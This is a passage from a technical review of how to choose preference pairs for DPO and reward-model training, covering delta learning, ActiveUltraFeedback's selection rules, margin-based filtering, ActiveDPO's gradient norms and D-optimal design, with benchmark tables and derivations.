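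The gains were much smaller for ordinary quality. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a related 3-billion-parameter model answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the larger model to prefer its own responses over the smaller model's. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own responses instead lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's responses lowered it to 63.2.

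### Matching an expensive dataset with small models

The larger experiment started from Tülu 3, an openly documented language model. Its developers had collected responses from strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o grade them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model. For each prompt, they took one response from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and always treated the larger model's response as the better one, without using an annotator.

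| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion parameters | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion parameters | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion parameters | 63.4 |
| The original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The best of these cheap datasets did as well as the original, although GPT-4o graded its preferred responses lower, averaging 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for the original's. When GPT-4o labeled the same pairs, it preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, so paying for them brought no overall benefit.

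To find out how large the gap in quality should be, they made 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. Performance after DPO rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the better response mattered mainly when it was well below that of the model being trained.

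Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the preferred response came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. DPO can make both responses in a pair less probable while increasing the difference between them, and it did so here. The researchers suspect that this does the most harm when both responses are much better than the model's own, because the model then unlearns good behaviour.

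The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have since used delta learning in their training, according to Melikidze and colleagues. They say its main limitation is that it needs two models from one family and can work only in subjects that the family's training covered. In a specialist field, the larger model may be no better than the smaller one.

### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove that the idea works in a simple setting. A student classifier has weights $\theta$ and gives label 1 to an input $x$ with probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$. A stronger teacher with weights $\theta_c$ supplies the preferred label, $y_c$, and a weaker teacher with weights $\theta_r$ supplies the rejected one, $y_r$. Training increases $\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x)$. The gradient of each term contains the student's own prediction, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves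 $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. For inputs from a standard normal distribution, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c-y_r)\,x\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}\right)$$

The student therefore moves towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one, however good it already is. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles between the true weights and those of the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. The part of the step that points towards the true weights is proportional to $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive even if both teachers are poor. The rest of the step comes from the teachers' errors. Training helps if

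$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

where $e$ measures how far the teachers' errors push the student further into its own. With many dimensions, unrelated errors hardly overlap, so $e$ is close to zero and most pairs of teachers meet the condition.

The theorem guarantees an improvement, though it may be tiny. Suppose the student is right 79.5% of the time and the two teachers 60% and 53% (cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1). If all their errors are unrelated, training that stops at the best point raises the student's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, while moving 20 times as far in the same direction lowers it to about 69%. The gain is larger if the teachers make similar mistakes, because shared mistakes cancel in the subtraction. With a correlation of 0.9 between the teachers' errors, the best gain is about 0.8 points. This might help explain why two models from the same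 family make good pairs, although the paper doesn't test it.

### Predicting the gap before labelling

Melikidze and colleagues built ActiveUltraFeedback to find large quality gaps without relying on model size. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each write a response. Each model receives a random instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest, which adds variety. An ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen Skywork reward model predicts each response's score. A selection rule picks two responses, a judge model labels the pair, and the ensemble trains on the labels after every 64 prompts.

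The judge, a version of Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters, grades each response on four criteria, and the response with the higher average wins. For each criterion, the researchers average the possible grades, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each. This removed ties, which made up 14.7% of results when the judge wrote down a single grade. Letting the judge reason before grading made it overconfident and slightly less accurate.

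The paper proposes two selection rules. Both use the interval $r_j \pm \beta u_j$ for each response, where $r_j$ and $u_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores across the heads.

Double reverse Thompson sampling looks for one good and one bad response:

1. Draw a random score for every response from its interval. The response with the highest score is the first in the query.
2. Draw new scores. The response with the lowest score is the second.
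3. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 2. After a fixed number of failures, pick the second response at random.

DeltaUCB involves no random draws. It assumes the best case for one response and the worst case for the other, and picks the pair with the largest resulting gap:

$$(j^*,k^*) = \arg\max_{j \ne k}\;\big[(r_j+\beta u_j)-(r_k-\beta u_k)\big] = \arg\max_{j \ne k}\;\big[(r_j-r_k)+\beta(u_j+u_k)\big]$$

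The right-hand side adds the predicted margin to the uncertainty about both responses. Zhao and Jun's rule for reward models also combines a margin with its uncertainty, but it subtracts the margin, so among pairs with equal uncertainty it selects the one with the smallest margin rather than the largest.

With $\beta = 1$, the intervals in the four-response example run from 1.0 to 2.0 for A, 1.4 to 2.2 for B, −0.03 to 2.23 for C and −1.2 to −0.8 for D. D always gets the lowest score, so double reverse Thompson sampling always includes it. The other response is B about 65% of the time, A 18% and C 17%. DeltaUCB picks C and D because their optimistic gap of 3.43 is slightly larger than the 3.40 for B and D. A rule based on the predicted margin alone would pick B and D.

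The label on C and D would probably be no surprise, because all three heads give C at least an 82% chance of winning. Under these rules, annotators are therefore often paid to confirm what the ensemble already predicts. That makes sense if the goal is to give DPO reliable pairs with a wide gap. None of the paper's comparisons tests whether the ensemble's prediction could replace the label, but Geng and colleagues got no benefit from the GPT-4o labels, which suggests that it might.

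### Results for DPO and reward models

Melikidze and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and compared nine ways of choosing a pair of responses for each prompt. They trained the Tülu 3 starting model on each resulting dataset with DPO and measured its average gain on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. They also trained a separate reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the starting model scored 0.506 on the four benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

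| How the pair is chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Gain on four benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Average grades of winner and loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52, 3.56 |
| Best of four, with another of the four | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 | 4.75, 3.81 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 | 4.93, 1.61 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion over 0.6 billion parameters | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.55, 2.92 |
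| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67, 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86, 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 | 4.86, 4.68 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75, 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71, 2.11 |

MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating any other, then pairs it with the response against which that chance is lowest. Like double Thompson sampling, it finds excellent responses but pairs each with one that is almost as good. Infomax instead selects mostly responses from small models, because their grades are erratic here, while large recent models reliably earn high grades. The 30 models never improve, which fits the earlier explanation for infomax's poor results with a fixed language model in 2024.

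The last column also shows how well the ensemble predicted quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling achieved an average gap of 2.8 points, 84% of the 3.3 points a developer could get by having the judge grade all 30 responses. The Skywork model under the heads, which had already learned from millions of comparisons, probably explains much of this accuracy. The predicted gaps could be much less accurate in a field that those comparisons didn't cover.

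Random pairs already had an average gap of almost 1 point, well above the 0.55 at which Geng and colleagues saw performance level off, but wider gaps still brought large gains. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the judges differ. Also, a random pair's gap is always positive because the judge picks the winner, whereas the gap in a fixed pairing is negative when the larger model writes the worse response, as it sometimes does. Still, the result casts doubt on 0.55 as a general threshold.

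The four-benchmark average also depends heavily on AlpacaEval 2.0, where double reverse Thompson sampling gained 0.259. Without that benchmark, the method's average gain falls to 0.083, compared with 0.036 for random pairs and 0.077 for the fixed pair of Qwen models. Its advantage over random pairs is therefore smaller than the four-benchmark average suggests.

The gains were lower over five random seeds. On the four benchmarks, double reverse Thompson sampling gained 0.114 and DeltaUCB gained 0.101, both still far above random choice. On RewardBench 2, their average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the gain from random choice in its single run. The researchers had tuned each rule separately for DPO and for reward models, so different settings may explain part of the drop. Even so, the evidence that these rules improve reward models is much weaker than the evidence for DPO.

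The savings in labels are also larger with DPO than with reward models. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule gave better results than 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the paper's claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a complete dataset collected without active selection, a saving of about a third.

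Both rules depend on having bad responses to choose from. Restricting double reverse Thompson sampling to the 15 largest models reduced its gain on the four benchmarks from 0.112 to 0.017. The gain was 0.073 with the 15 smallest models, and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest combined. A developer could therefore generate a third as many responses and keep most of the gain, as long as the models differ widely in quality. A developer who samples every response from one good model may not get large enough differences in quality for these rules to help.

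### Other training objectives

DPO is one of several losses for training directly on preferences. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO, which aims to maximize the win rate against a fixed model, and SimPO, which uses the average log probability per token as the implicit reward. These are the gains on the four benchmarks:

| How the pair is chosen | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
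| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Best of four, with another of the four | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion over 0.6 billion parameters | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

Double reverse Thompson sampling is at or near the top in every column, but its lead over random choice shrinks from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. Five repeated SimPO runs on one dataset had a standard deviation of 0.015, so the SimPO lead could be due to chance. DeltaUCB's lead with IPO is only 0.003. The new rules still reached their best performance with far fewer pairs than the alternatives, so they save labels under all three objectives. But with the full set of labels, much of the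 benefit seems specific to DPO.

The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of pairs. SimPO with random pairs gained 0.166, more than DPO gained with any selection rule. A developer considering active selection for DPO could first check whether a different loss gives a similar improvement without extra labels.

### Filtering pairs that already have labels

Several other studies examine which pairs in a labelled dataset are best for training. Selecting those pairs saves computing time and can improve the final model, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because a judge, a reward model or a person has already compared every pair. The results are relevant here only as evidence about what makes a pair useful.

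Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied a common recipe in which a model writes several responses, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the best and the worst. As the number of responses grew, the recipe stopped helping and sometimes gave worse results. To find out why, they generated 200 responses per prompt and kept seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four language models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

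In most cases, the best pairing was a response scoring two standard deviations above the mean with one scoring two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, about 3 points more than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairs with small gaps did badly, with responses one and two standard deviations above the mean giving only 34.6%. Training on the best and worst responses produced the lowest loss, so the researchers suspect that the model overfits to such easy comparisons. They recommend pairing the best of all the responses with the worst of five random ones. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the exact position may matter less than avoiding the extreme.

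Two other studies reach opposite conclusions about pairs that a model orders wrongly. Qi and colleagues kept the pairs with the lowest signed implicit margins, giving priority to those the model confidently gets wrong. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed these pairs. They trained models with DPO on half of a dataset, computed the DPO loss on the other half, and ranked the pairs by their average loss over three such models. A pair's loss is high when its signed margin is low, so both studies rank pairs by essentially the same quantity. Gao and colleagues report that dropping the half of UltraFeedback with the highest loss raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 9–16% over ordinary DPO.

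The studies may conflict because they computed the margins with different models. Qi and colleagues used a Llama model that had already gone through DPO, and its mistakes may reflect gaps in its knowledge that new data can fill. The scoring models in the other study had learned from the same dataset, so a high loss means that a pair contradicts what they learned from the other pairs. The effect sizes also favour removing the pairs, since keeping them improved DPO by only about 1 percentage point over a random selection of the same size.

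Gao and colleagues tested whether the high-loss pairs had wrong labels by reversing the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, which didn't help. This is weak evidence against labelling errors, because reversing labels corrects more than it spoils only if over half of them are wrong. The test also used a dataset known for its clean labels, while difficult pairs did the most harm in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mistakes. The researchers' explanation is that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support, they found that Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and the version with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%.

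*Less is More* also treats unclear pairs as a source of error. Suppose a response is better by a margin of 1, which should make it win 73% of the time, but random errors raise or lower the margin by 2 with equal probability. It then wins 61% of the time on average, and a model trained on the labels learns a margin of about 0.45. The errors thus shrink the learned margin towards zero. Selecting pairs with a large margin counteracts this shrinkage because errors rarely reverse their order.

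The method takes one margin from a reward model and another from a small language model trained with DPO on part of the data. It converts each margin into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, and combines them:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.8 combine to 0.94, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69, so a pair ranks high only if both models give its label a high probability. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback raised AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates by 3–8 percentage points compared with training on the full dataset.

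Huang and colleagues proposed treating the two margins differently. DPO has done its job when the implicit margin equals the true difference in reward, so they measured how far a pair still has to go:

$$M = m_r - m_\pi$$

Here $m_r$ is the absolute difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, and $m_\pi$ is the absolute value of the implicit margin.

A pair gets a high value if the reward model scores the two responses very differently but the language model hasn't yet learned that difference. The absolute values protect against wrong labels, because if the language model strongly prefers the losing response, the second term is large and the pair drops in the ranking. Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest values gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 than training on a random 40%, by 2.5 percentage points for Llama models and 6.2 for Gemma models. Selecting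 by either margin alone also beat random choice, but by less. The constant $\beta$ in the implicit reward sets the relative weight of the two margins, and developers have to tune it.

### Reconciling the findings on margins

These studies and those in the previous section disagree less than their recommendations suggest, because they measure different margins:

| Study | Which margin | Which model measured it | Before or after labelling | What was trained | Pairs that worked best |
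|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | implicit | the language model in training | before | language model, DPO | largest |
| Yang and colleagues | implicit | the language model in training | before | language model, DPO | smallest |
| Zhao and Jun | predicted score | the reward model in training | before | reward model | small for their uncertainty |
| Melikidze and colleagues | predicted score | an ensemble on a trained reward model | before | language model, DPO, IPO and SimPO | large |
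| Melikidze and colleagues | predicted score | an ensemble on a trained reward model | before | reward model | large, but by a doubtful amount |
| Geng and colleagues | judge's grades | GPT-4o, to analyse the pairs | no labels needed | language model, DPO | at least moderate |
| Xiao and colleagues | reward score | a separate reward model | after | language model, DPO | large, but not the largest |
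| Huang and colleagues | reward score and implicit | a reward model and the language model to be trained | after | language model, mainly SimPO | large reward margin, small implicit margin |
| *Less is More* | reward score and implicit | a reward model and a small language model | after | language model, DPO | large on both |
| Gao and colleagues | signed implicit | models trained on the rest of the dataset | after | language model, DPO | all but the lowest |
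| Qi and colleagues | signed implicit | another model, already trained with DPO | after | language model with DPO, and reward model | lowest |

Pairs with a large quality gap, as measured by a judge or an independent reward model, work better for training a language model directly. Every study in the table that used such a measure agrees on this, although the benefit can level off or reverse when the gap is extreme. The studies disagree only about implicit margins. A large implicit margin can mean that the quality gap is wide, that the model has already learned the pair, or that the model is confidently wrong. *Less is More* selects pairs with large implicit margins because it uses the margins to check labels, while Huang and colleagues select pairs with small ones to find what the model still has to learn.

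Before labelling pairs, a developer can choose among them by using a trained reward model to predict the quality gap and the language model to compute the implicit margin. The combined measure may not work as well with predicted gaps as with known ones. This has not yet been tested, and the result will depend on the reward model's accuracy.

### Do reward models need different pairs?

A simple reading of these results is that uncertain pairs suit reward models and clear gaps suit direct training of a language model. The first comparison in ActiveUltraFeedback seems to support it. Infomax did worse than random choice for DPO but slightly better for reward models, while the fixed pair of Qwen models did best for DPO and worst for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other sets of prompts, which allows a better test. These are the gains on RewardBench 2:

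| How the pair is chosen | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Both combined | Tülu 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.223 | 0.269 | 0.360 | 0.283 |
| Infomax | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.300 | 0.306 | 0.287 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion over 0.6 billion parameters | 0.100 | 0.129 | 0.153 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.312 | 0.256 | 0.309 | 0.348 | 0.306 |
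| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.262 | 0.292 | 0.383 | 0.319 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.344 | 0.328 |

The results support the part of this reading about DPO. On all four sets of prompts, infomax gained no more than 0.020 on the four benchmarks, while both new rules gained at least 0.088. The results don't support the part about reward models, where infomax was no better than random choice on average and did worse than choosing the best and worst responses on every set. Qi and colleagues provide further evidence against a strict division, because their low-margin pairs beat a random selection for both DPO and reward models. For reward models, those pairs improved accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points.

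Diversity of responses may matter more for reward models than the size of the quality gap. The fixed pair of Qwen models has a wide gap, but all the responses come from just two models, so a reward model trained on them could learn to recognize the larger model's style. Double Thompson sampling selects almost only excellent responses. Random choice covers the whole range of quality and does well. Melikidze and colleagues also suggest diversity as the explanation, though they didn't vary it separately from the gap.

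A developer who trains a reward model can also use different pairs to train the reward model and the language model. Asghari and colleagues, for example, label only uncertain pairs but also train the language model on clear comparisons that the reward model supplies without labels. With DPO alone, the language model trains on every labelled pair, so uncertain pairs are a much worse choice.

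## Selecting data for direct preference optimization from model gradients

DPO's implicit rewards give every pair a predicted margin but don't show how much evidence supports it. The language model's gradients can provide this information without an ensemble.

### Measuring uncertainty with gradients

The gradient of a response's implicit reward has one number for each parameter of the model, which shows how fast the reward changes as that parameter changes. Subtracting one response's gradient from the other's gives

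$$g = \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(x,y_2) = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

The reference model drops out, as before. A DPO training step adds a multiple of $g$ to the parameters if the annotator prefers $y_1$ and subtracts a multiple of $g$ if the annotator prefers $y_2$.

The direction of $g$ determines which other pairs a label affects. Suppose the model takes one small step on a label that favours the first response in pair $a$. The difference between the implicit rewards in another pair, $b$, then changes by approximately

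$$\eta\, w\, g_a^\top g_b$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the gradient weight. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are at right angles, their product is zero and the model learns nothing about pair $b$. If they point the same way, a label on $a$ does much the same work as a label on $b$. A pair is therefore most worth labelling if its $g$ lies far from the directions that labelled pairs already cover.

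To keep track of those directions, a selection rule can add up a matrix over all the labelled pairs and use it to measure each new pair:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{labelled pairs}} g\,g^\top, \qquad \|g\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$$

The matrix $V$ records how much the labelled pairs have differed in each direction, starting from a small amount $\lambda$ in every direction. The norm is the length of the new pair's $g$ after shrinking it most in the directions where the labelled pairs have differed most. The norm has the same form as the simplified Laplace formula from earlier, with gradients in place of a reward model's features.

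Suppose a model has only two parameters, $\lambda$ is 1, and ten labelled pairs all had $g = (1, 0)$. The matrix $V$ then has 11 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The following three new pairs have gradient differences of the same length, but very different norms:

| Gradient difference of the new pair | Norm weighted by the inverse of V |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.30 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.82 |
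| (0, 1) | 1.00 |

The norm $\|g\|_{V^{-1}}$ also approximates how much an ensemble's predicted reward differences for a pair would vary, measured by their standard deviation. The ensemble here would consist of many copies of the model, with parameters scattered slightly around the current ones with covariance $V^{-1}$. One model can therefore be used in place of the whole ensemble.

Unlike the predicted margin, this measure works from the first batch, because the gradients of the implicit rewards already differ at the start of DPO, when the rewards themselves are all zero. The annotators' answers affect the norm only by changing the model during training. If an answer contradicts the model's prediction, the rule doesn't add uncertainty to similar pairs.

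*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) had already used this norm with features from a fixed encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers. Its rule, APO, is the special case where the reward is a weighted sum of the features, because the reward's gradient with respect to the weights is then the list of features.

### The error bound behind ActiveDPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, which appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, used gradients of the language model in training. They derive their rule from a bound on the error in a predicted reward difference. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the difference that the model predicts between two responses and $\Delta^*$ for the true one. Leaving out a scaling factor, the bound is

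$$|\Delta_\theta - \Delta^*| \le \nu\,\|g\|_{V^{-1}} + \varepsilon$$

and it holds for all pairs at once with high probability. Because $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$ are the same for every pair in a round, the pair with the largest norm is the one with the largest possible error under the bound. The rule picks that pair. Its prediction may still be accurate, since the bound limits the error without estimating it.

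The proof applies to a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The layers must be very wide so that the network's gradients hardly change during training and it behaves almost like a linear model with those gradients as features. The term $\varepsilon$ covers the remaining discrepancy. It shrinks roughly as the inverse sixth root of the width, so halving it takes a network about 64 times as wide. The proof also assumes that true rewards are bounded, that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the training loss penalizes moving away from the initial parameters.

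Language models are transformers, which have a different structure. Lin and colleagues cite a proof that very wide transformers also have nearly constant gradients. They also need the trained network's predictions to follow a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of unknown functions. They acknowledge that no general proof of this exists for transformers, so they rely on experimental evidence. Their experiments also use the ordinary DPO loss and compressed gradients, neither of which the bound covers.

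### Compressing the gradients

A gradient for a model with seven billion parameters has seven billion numbers. Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a LoRA adapter, which they estimate has 1–2% as many parameters as the model. That still leaves at least 70 million numbers per response, and $V$ would have about five quadrillion entries.

They therefore multiply each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to 8,192 numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such projections approximately preserve the inner products between vectors, which the norm depends on. With 8,192 dimensions, $V$ has about 67 million entries, few enough to store and invert. In their tests, smaller projections gave worse results, and larger ones gave no further improvement.

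They also scale every gradient to norm 1 before computing the norm of the difference, because otherwise the rule could choose pairs based on the length of their responses. After scaling, the norm of the difference depends only on the angle between the two responses' gradients. This normalization consistently helped on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, but hardly mattered on TLDR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the summaries vary less in length.

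The paper contradicts itself on whether the rule would otherwise favour short or long responses. According to the description of the method, longer texts have smaller gradients, which would favour short responses, but according to the discussion of the results, longer responses have larger gradients. The second claim seems more plausible for DPO, because an implicit reward sums contributions from every token. The finding cited for the first claim comes from research on instruction tuning, where the loss is usually averaged over tokens.

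### What the ActiveDPO experiments found

Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2 with seven billion parameters, Gemma with two billion and Qwen3 with four billion. After supervised fine-tuning, each round went as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random.
2. Generate three responses to each with the current model, which gives 3,000 candidate pairs.
3. Choose 50 pairs, updating $V$ after each choice so that the next pair differs from those already in the batch.
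4. Label the 50 pairs with a public reward model trained on human preferences.
5. Train the language model on them with DPO for four passes.

The experiments compared ActiveDPO with random choice, APO and the rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which favours large predicted margins. The main measure was the reward model's average score for responses to 100 prompts from each dataset. ActiveDPO generally had the highest average, although in one setting it ended close to the other methods. It also generally had the best win rate against the starting model in the last few rounds. The paper shows these results only as plots and doesn't state how many labels the method saved.

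As in the Google DeepMind studies, the labels and the evaluation came from the same source, so the difference might be smaller with a separate judge. ActiveDPO's lead over APO could also come partly from fresher responses, because Lin and colleagues' version of APO doesn't generate new ones with the updated model. They mention this in a footnote, but also say that only the choice of data differs between methods.

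Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma. On Llama-2, it did well on both datasets in the first round but later fell below random choice. Lin and colleagues suggest that many large margins early in training are mistakes that labels can correct, but that as the implicit rewards improve, a growing share belong to pairs the model already orders correctly, so labeling them improves the model little. This explanation fits Muldrew and colleagues' film-review experiment, in which the rule's lead shrank, but not their summarization experiment, in which it grew.

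A separate experiment tested whether different models need different data. The researchers split the fine-tuning data into two groups by subject and similarity of wording, and trained one copy of Gemma on each. They divided preference data into three sets in the same way and trained both copies on each set with DPO. The second set gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other.

This supports choosing data with the model being trained instead of a fixed encoder. But the researchers deliberately made the two copies different, and they formed the three sets by clustering texts. The experiment doesn't show that gradients can identify the set that a given model needs.

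They also note that the choice of selection method tends to matter less for larger models. Their largest model has seven billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about models of the size developers now deploy.

### D-optimal design

D-optimal design, a standard statistical method for choosing measurements before making them, selects the set that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix. Like $V$, this matrix summarizes how precisely the data determine a model's parameters. As *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains, a larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid, the region of parameter values that remain plausible.

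In the example with two parameters, the determinant of $V$ is 11. Labelling another pair with $g = (1, 0)$ would raise it to 12 and reduce the area of the plausible region by about 4%. Labelling a pair with $g = (0, 1)$ instead would raise it to 22 and reduce the area by about 29%. In general, adding a pair multiplies the determinant by $1 + \|g\|_{V^{-1}}^2$. The pair with the largest norm therefore increases the determinant most, which makes ActiveDPO a step-by-step version of D-optimal design.

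Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a D-optimal design directly from the DPO loss. They simplify the language model by treating everything below its last layer as fixed. The last hidden layer turns a prompt and response into a list of features, $\phi(x,y)$, and the model's probabilities are log-linear in them:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,\phi(x,y)^\top \theta}$$

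For pair $i$, let $\phi_i$ be the difference between the two responses' features, and $b_i$ the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities under the reference model. The predicted probability that the first response wins is then $p_i = \sigma(\beta(\phi_i^\top\theta - b_i))$. This is ordinary logistic regression apart from the two constants. The information matrix for a set $S$ of labelled pairs follows from the second derivatives of the loss:

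$$H = \beta^2 \sum_{i \in S} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

The main difference from $V$ is the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, the Fisher information from the case for near ties. If the feature differences for the earlier pairs (A, B) and (B, D) pointed in the same direction, the one for (B, D) would have to be about 2.1 times as long as the one for (A, B) to get the same priority. The rule thus gives priority to near ties in directions that the labels don't yet cover.

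*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes that designs without this factor, which model preferences as linear, may not be optimal.

Kveton and colleagues build the set one pair at a time. The method has two forms:

- The online form, ADPO, starts without labels. It fits the model to the labels so far, adds the pair that increases the determinant most, and asks for its label.
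- The offline form, ADPO+, already has a label for every pair. It fits the model to the full dataset first, then chooses a subset for the final training.

ADPO can reduce the number of labels a developer buys, while ADPO+ saves only computation. Kveton and colleagues also save time by refitting the model only when the number of labels has doubled and by considering 256 randomly drawn pairs at each step instead of the whole pool.

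Early estimates of $p_i$ can be badly wrong, so the method subtracts three standard errors from each predicted margin and treats the pair as a tie if the result is below zero. A pair therefore loses priority only once the model's prediction of the better response is fairly certain. Zhao and Jun's rule similarly compares the margin with its confidence interval. Leaving out the subtraction made no major difference with larger numbers of labels.

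### Guarantees and results for the log-linear model

Kveton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest error in any pair's reward difference is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels. The error is relative to the model that DPO would find with unlimited labels. Four times as many labels halve the bound.

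The proof assumes that the log-linear model is correct and that its features and weights are bounded. Because the method can query each pair only once, the proof also assumes that the candidate pool is diverse enough that the best unused pair is never much less informative than a pair already used. The paper doesn't establish how diverse a real pool is.

The bound is too loose to be very informative about language models. In the experiments below, the models have 4,096 features and the largest subset has 4,096 pairs, so $d/\sqrt{n}$ is 64, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof's assumptions already limit the error to 2, and $d/\sqrt{n}$ would fall below that only with more than four million labels. The theorem also doesn't compare the method with random selection, so evidence for an advantage has to come from experiments.

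The first experiments match the theory closely. Kveton and colleagues simulated preferences from two image-classification datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 384 features and 65,536 candidate pairs. On CIFAR-10, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to reach the same largest error as random choice did with 32,768, and fewer than 16,384 to match APO with 32,768.

Those savings are for the version that has every label in advance. ADPO came second on the largest error. With larger samples, it beat random choice, APO and the large-margin rule on all three error measures. The paper doesn't report how many labels ADPO saved.

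The researchers then used 5,000 prompts from Nectar, a preference dataset, with two responses each. They trained Phi-3 and the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. ADPO+ clearly had the best log-loss and the widest average margin between preferred and rejected responses. ADPO was among the best three of the five methods for larger samples. No method was clearly best at predicting which response was preferred, perhaps because many responses were similar in quality.

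These averages cover all 5,000 pairs, including those used for training, and the largest subset contains more than four-fifths of the pool. They therefore show how well each method fitted the pool but give little evidence about new prompts. The researchers also didn't test the quality of the trained models' responses.

### The Sharpe ratio of two possible gradients

Labeling a pair of responses produces one of two gradients, depending on which response the annotator prefers. In *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) select pairs by the sizes of both gradients. They argue that a large average size isn't enough. If one response is gibberish, preferring it would produce a huge gradient, but the annotator is very unlikely to do so, and the more probable label would barely change the model.

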